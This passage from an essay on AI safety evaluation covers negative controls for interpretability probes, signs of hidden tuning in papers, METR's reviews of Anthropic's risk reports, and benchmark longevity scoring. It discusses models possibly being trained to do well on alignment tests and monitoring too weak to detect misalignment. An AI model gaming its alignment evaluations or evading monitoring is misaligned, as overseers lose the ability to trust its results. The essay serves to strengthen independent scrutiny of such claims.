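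Other controls replace the trained network itself. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Randomising the classifier's upper layers destroyed much of what it had learned, yet some popular methods still produced almost the same picture. People could recognise the object in the highlighted outlines, which made them look like explanations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that a widely used technique for extracting meaningful features from language models got similar interpretability scores on trained models and on models with random parameters.

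These results show that the original scores couldn't distinguish an interesting network from a random one, though the trained networks may still contain something interesting. When a safety claim relies on a probe, an evaluator should therefore ask for the scores of an untrained model and a random probe before asking how the company chose which layer to probe.

### What an outsider can infer without a log

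Most readers have only the published paper. A missing tuning log isn't suspicious in itself, since few researchers keep one. Adkins and colleagues write that many published results in reinforcement learning rely on a mix of default settings and informal hand-tuning, which often leaves no record. But even without a log, a paper can contain signs of tuning.

**An oddly specific constant** is a reason to ask how it was chosen, but not proof of hidden tuning. A threshold of 0.5 could be a default, but one of 0.437 must have been chosen some other way, perhaps through a proper search on validation data or from an earlier paper. A round number may also have been tuned, since a researcher could have tried 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the best.

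**Settings that differ by environment** are stronger evidence of hidden tuning, especially when the paper gives no rule for choosing them. If a detector uses layer 22 for trivia and layer 31 for sales conversations, someone must have chosen those layers, and a user with a third environment has no way to choose one. A formula based on something users can measure, such as the average score of answers they know to be honest, would remove most of the concern.

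**A narrow working range** can be a sign of hidden tuning. In the vase example, the penalty worked only for weights between 3 and 10. If any weight from 0.01 to 100 had seemed reasonable beforehand, a blind guess on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally, would have had about a 13% chance of landing in the working range. The designer therefore probably searched for the weight or already knew something about the room. Plotting performance against a setting is good practice because it lets readers do this calculation.

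A paper that reports only successes may have left out experiments that failed. Suppose it describes twelve independent experiments, each with an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the effect is real. The chance that all twelve would succeed is then 0.8¹², or about 7%. A perfect record is less suspicious when the effects are so large that failure was never likely.

**Unequal tuning of baselines.** Researchers often run hundreds of trials of a new method but run the baselines on default settings or copy their scores from older papers. This difference in tuning can decide which method scores higher, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found when they carefully tuned plain training. Readers can compare how many settings the researchers tried for each method. A small lead is weak evidence if only the winning method was tuned.

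Public code and earlier drafts can include details that the paper omits, as the published code did for CLIP's prompts. If the metric changed between drafts, there may be a good reason, but readers should look for the result under the old metric.

None of these signs can show how large the bias is, and a researcher who tuned heavily but wrote carefully could leave none of them. They are most useful for deciding which of the seven checks to ask for. For example, a reader can ask for a run with one fixed setting if the paper used different settings in each environment, or for the log if it reports a perfect record.

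### How far current practice allows these checks

AI developers now let some outsiders examine their safety claims before or after publication. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk reports, does much of this work. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found familiar mistakes in a survey of Anthropic staff who used the models. Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary of the results. The survey was also too small, and its answer options too coarse, to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

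METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Finding a flaw in the evidence for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, into eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in most situations without Anthropic having noticed. This claim rests partly on Anthropic's own alignment assessment of the models. A good result on an assessment is weaker evidence if developers used the same or similar tests to decide how to train the model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught models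 to do well on alignment benchmarks. A log of which tests influenced training would help outsiders judge this.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

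Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version had no way to correct for this. The examples did not reverse the reviewers' conclusion, which depended mostly on what the models could not yet do, but monitoring will matter more as the models improve.

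The review was also limited as an audit. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. They could check whether the conclusions followed from the report's evidence, but reviewers who have only a written report can't repeat a selection step, run a negative control or count the tests Anthropic tried and dropped. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

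In November METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from the same investigation, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree. The terms allowed METR to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers at least know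 that they are relying on METR's judgement.

The people who build public safety tests have even less contact with the systems that developers release. Li and colleagues interviewed five such people, four of them in industry, between November 2025 and January 2026. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations did not use published benchmarks. They relied instead on attempts to provoke bad behaviour, records of real conversations, and user complaints, and they kept changing their tests as new problems appeared.

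It can be harder to tune a model to a test that changes often, and tests based on real conversations are more likely to resemble real use. But companies rarely let outsiders examine internal tests of this kind, so if the reported rate of bad behaviour halves in a year, they can't tell whether the model got better or the test got easier.

Only one of the five interviewed benchmark creators regularly updated their benchmark after publishing it. That person gave each dataset an estimated expiry date, believing that a test prompt is valid only until someone shares it. The other four had not updated theirs and had no plans to. One of them had intended to, but lost the incentive because nobody could say whether developers were using the benchmark. Five people, mostly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, are too few to show how common this is. Their accounts are still useful evidence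 because they had every reason to present benchmarks as useful.

### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the documentation of 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relied on it, along with 196 ways to reduce that risk. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, uses an engineering method that calculates risk as severity multiplied by likelihood.

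One of the 57 failures is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which makes adaptive reuse possible. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8 and, as with every failure, a starting likelihood of 1, so the initial risk is 0.8. If a benchmark restricts testing on demand, BenchRisk cuts the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls to 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, and the benchmark earns the difference of 0.56 points. The points for failures of the same kind add up to a score from 0, if the benchmark has dealt with none of the known risk, to 100, if it has dealt with all of it.

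Longevity scores, which measure how well a benchmark will stay reliable with use, are by far the lowest. AILuminate, a commercial safety test, scored 75, and the private version of the original ARC-AGI puzzles scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, and 20 of the 26 scored 11 or less. BBQ and TruthfulQA, two of the tests Gringras used to compare scaffolds, both scored 0. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores more to the benchmarks' purpose than to carelessness, because academic researchers are under pressure to publish their data so that others can repeat their work.

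BenchRisk can help an evaluator decide which questions to ask, but its scores are partly a matter of opinion because experts estimated each severity and each reduction. When five of the researchers separately scored BBQ, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 items. The system also accepts benchmark developers' statements about their own practices without requiring evidence, so a developer who says that no outsider has seen the test items gets the same credit as one who can prove it.

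At least one BenchRisk researcher also helped create AILuminate, which came first overall. That is a reason for caution, although at least one also helped create BBQ, which scored 0 for longevity. It is still unclear whether high longevity scores predict anything. McGregor and colleagues looked at how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks and found slower progress on the private ARC-AGI puzzles, but they say the sample is far too small for a conclusion.

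### What the checks cost

Keeping a test secret is the simplest protection against tuning, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults in the test. In the lie detector example, the evaluator had to examine the test and run an untrained model on it to discover that the instructions gave away the lies. If the company had kept its 400 answers secret, the flaw would still have raised every detector's score, and nobody outside the company could have noticed. A reasonable compromise is to let an independent evaluator run controls on the secret items and to publish each set of items after retiring it.

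A held-out environment also loses some value each time someone uses it, and the loss depends on how much the developer learns. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 independent test items and tells the developer only whether each version passed. By the same counting argument as for leaderboards, the guaranteed margin of error grows from 4.3 percentage points for a single use to 7.3 after ten such answers and 19 after a hundred. These are worst cases, but an evaluator can use them to limit the number of uses before the work begins. Publishing exact scores would use up the test faster. Using separate tests for selection and final evaluation, as Chen and colleagues did in August 2026, keeps selection from using up the final test.

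A full log of training experiments would be valuable to a competitor, and Anthropic described its November redactions as an attempt to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Publishing full logs of safety work could also help attackers, because a log of attempts to make a model help with a cyberattack would include the attempts that worked.

But a log keeps much of its value without those details. The lie detector company could publish the number of versions it tried, the median and worst scores, and how often it had looked at the test, without revealing how to build the detector. It could give the full log to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. To prove that it had not rewritten the log afterwards, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file each week, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. The company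 could still leave some experiments out of the log, so an evaluator would want to compare the log with the company's computing bills.

Evaluators can also tune. If they try a detector in twenty environments and report only the one where it fails, they make the same mistake as the company, in the opposite direction. They should choose the environments and the passing score before they begin, and keep a log of their own. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge how well they did the job. METR's own investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell short of this. As Cotra acknowledges, METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code.
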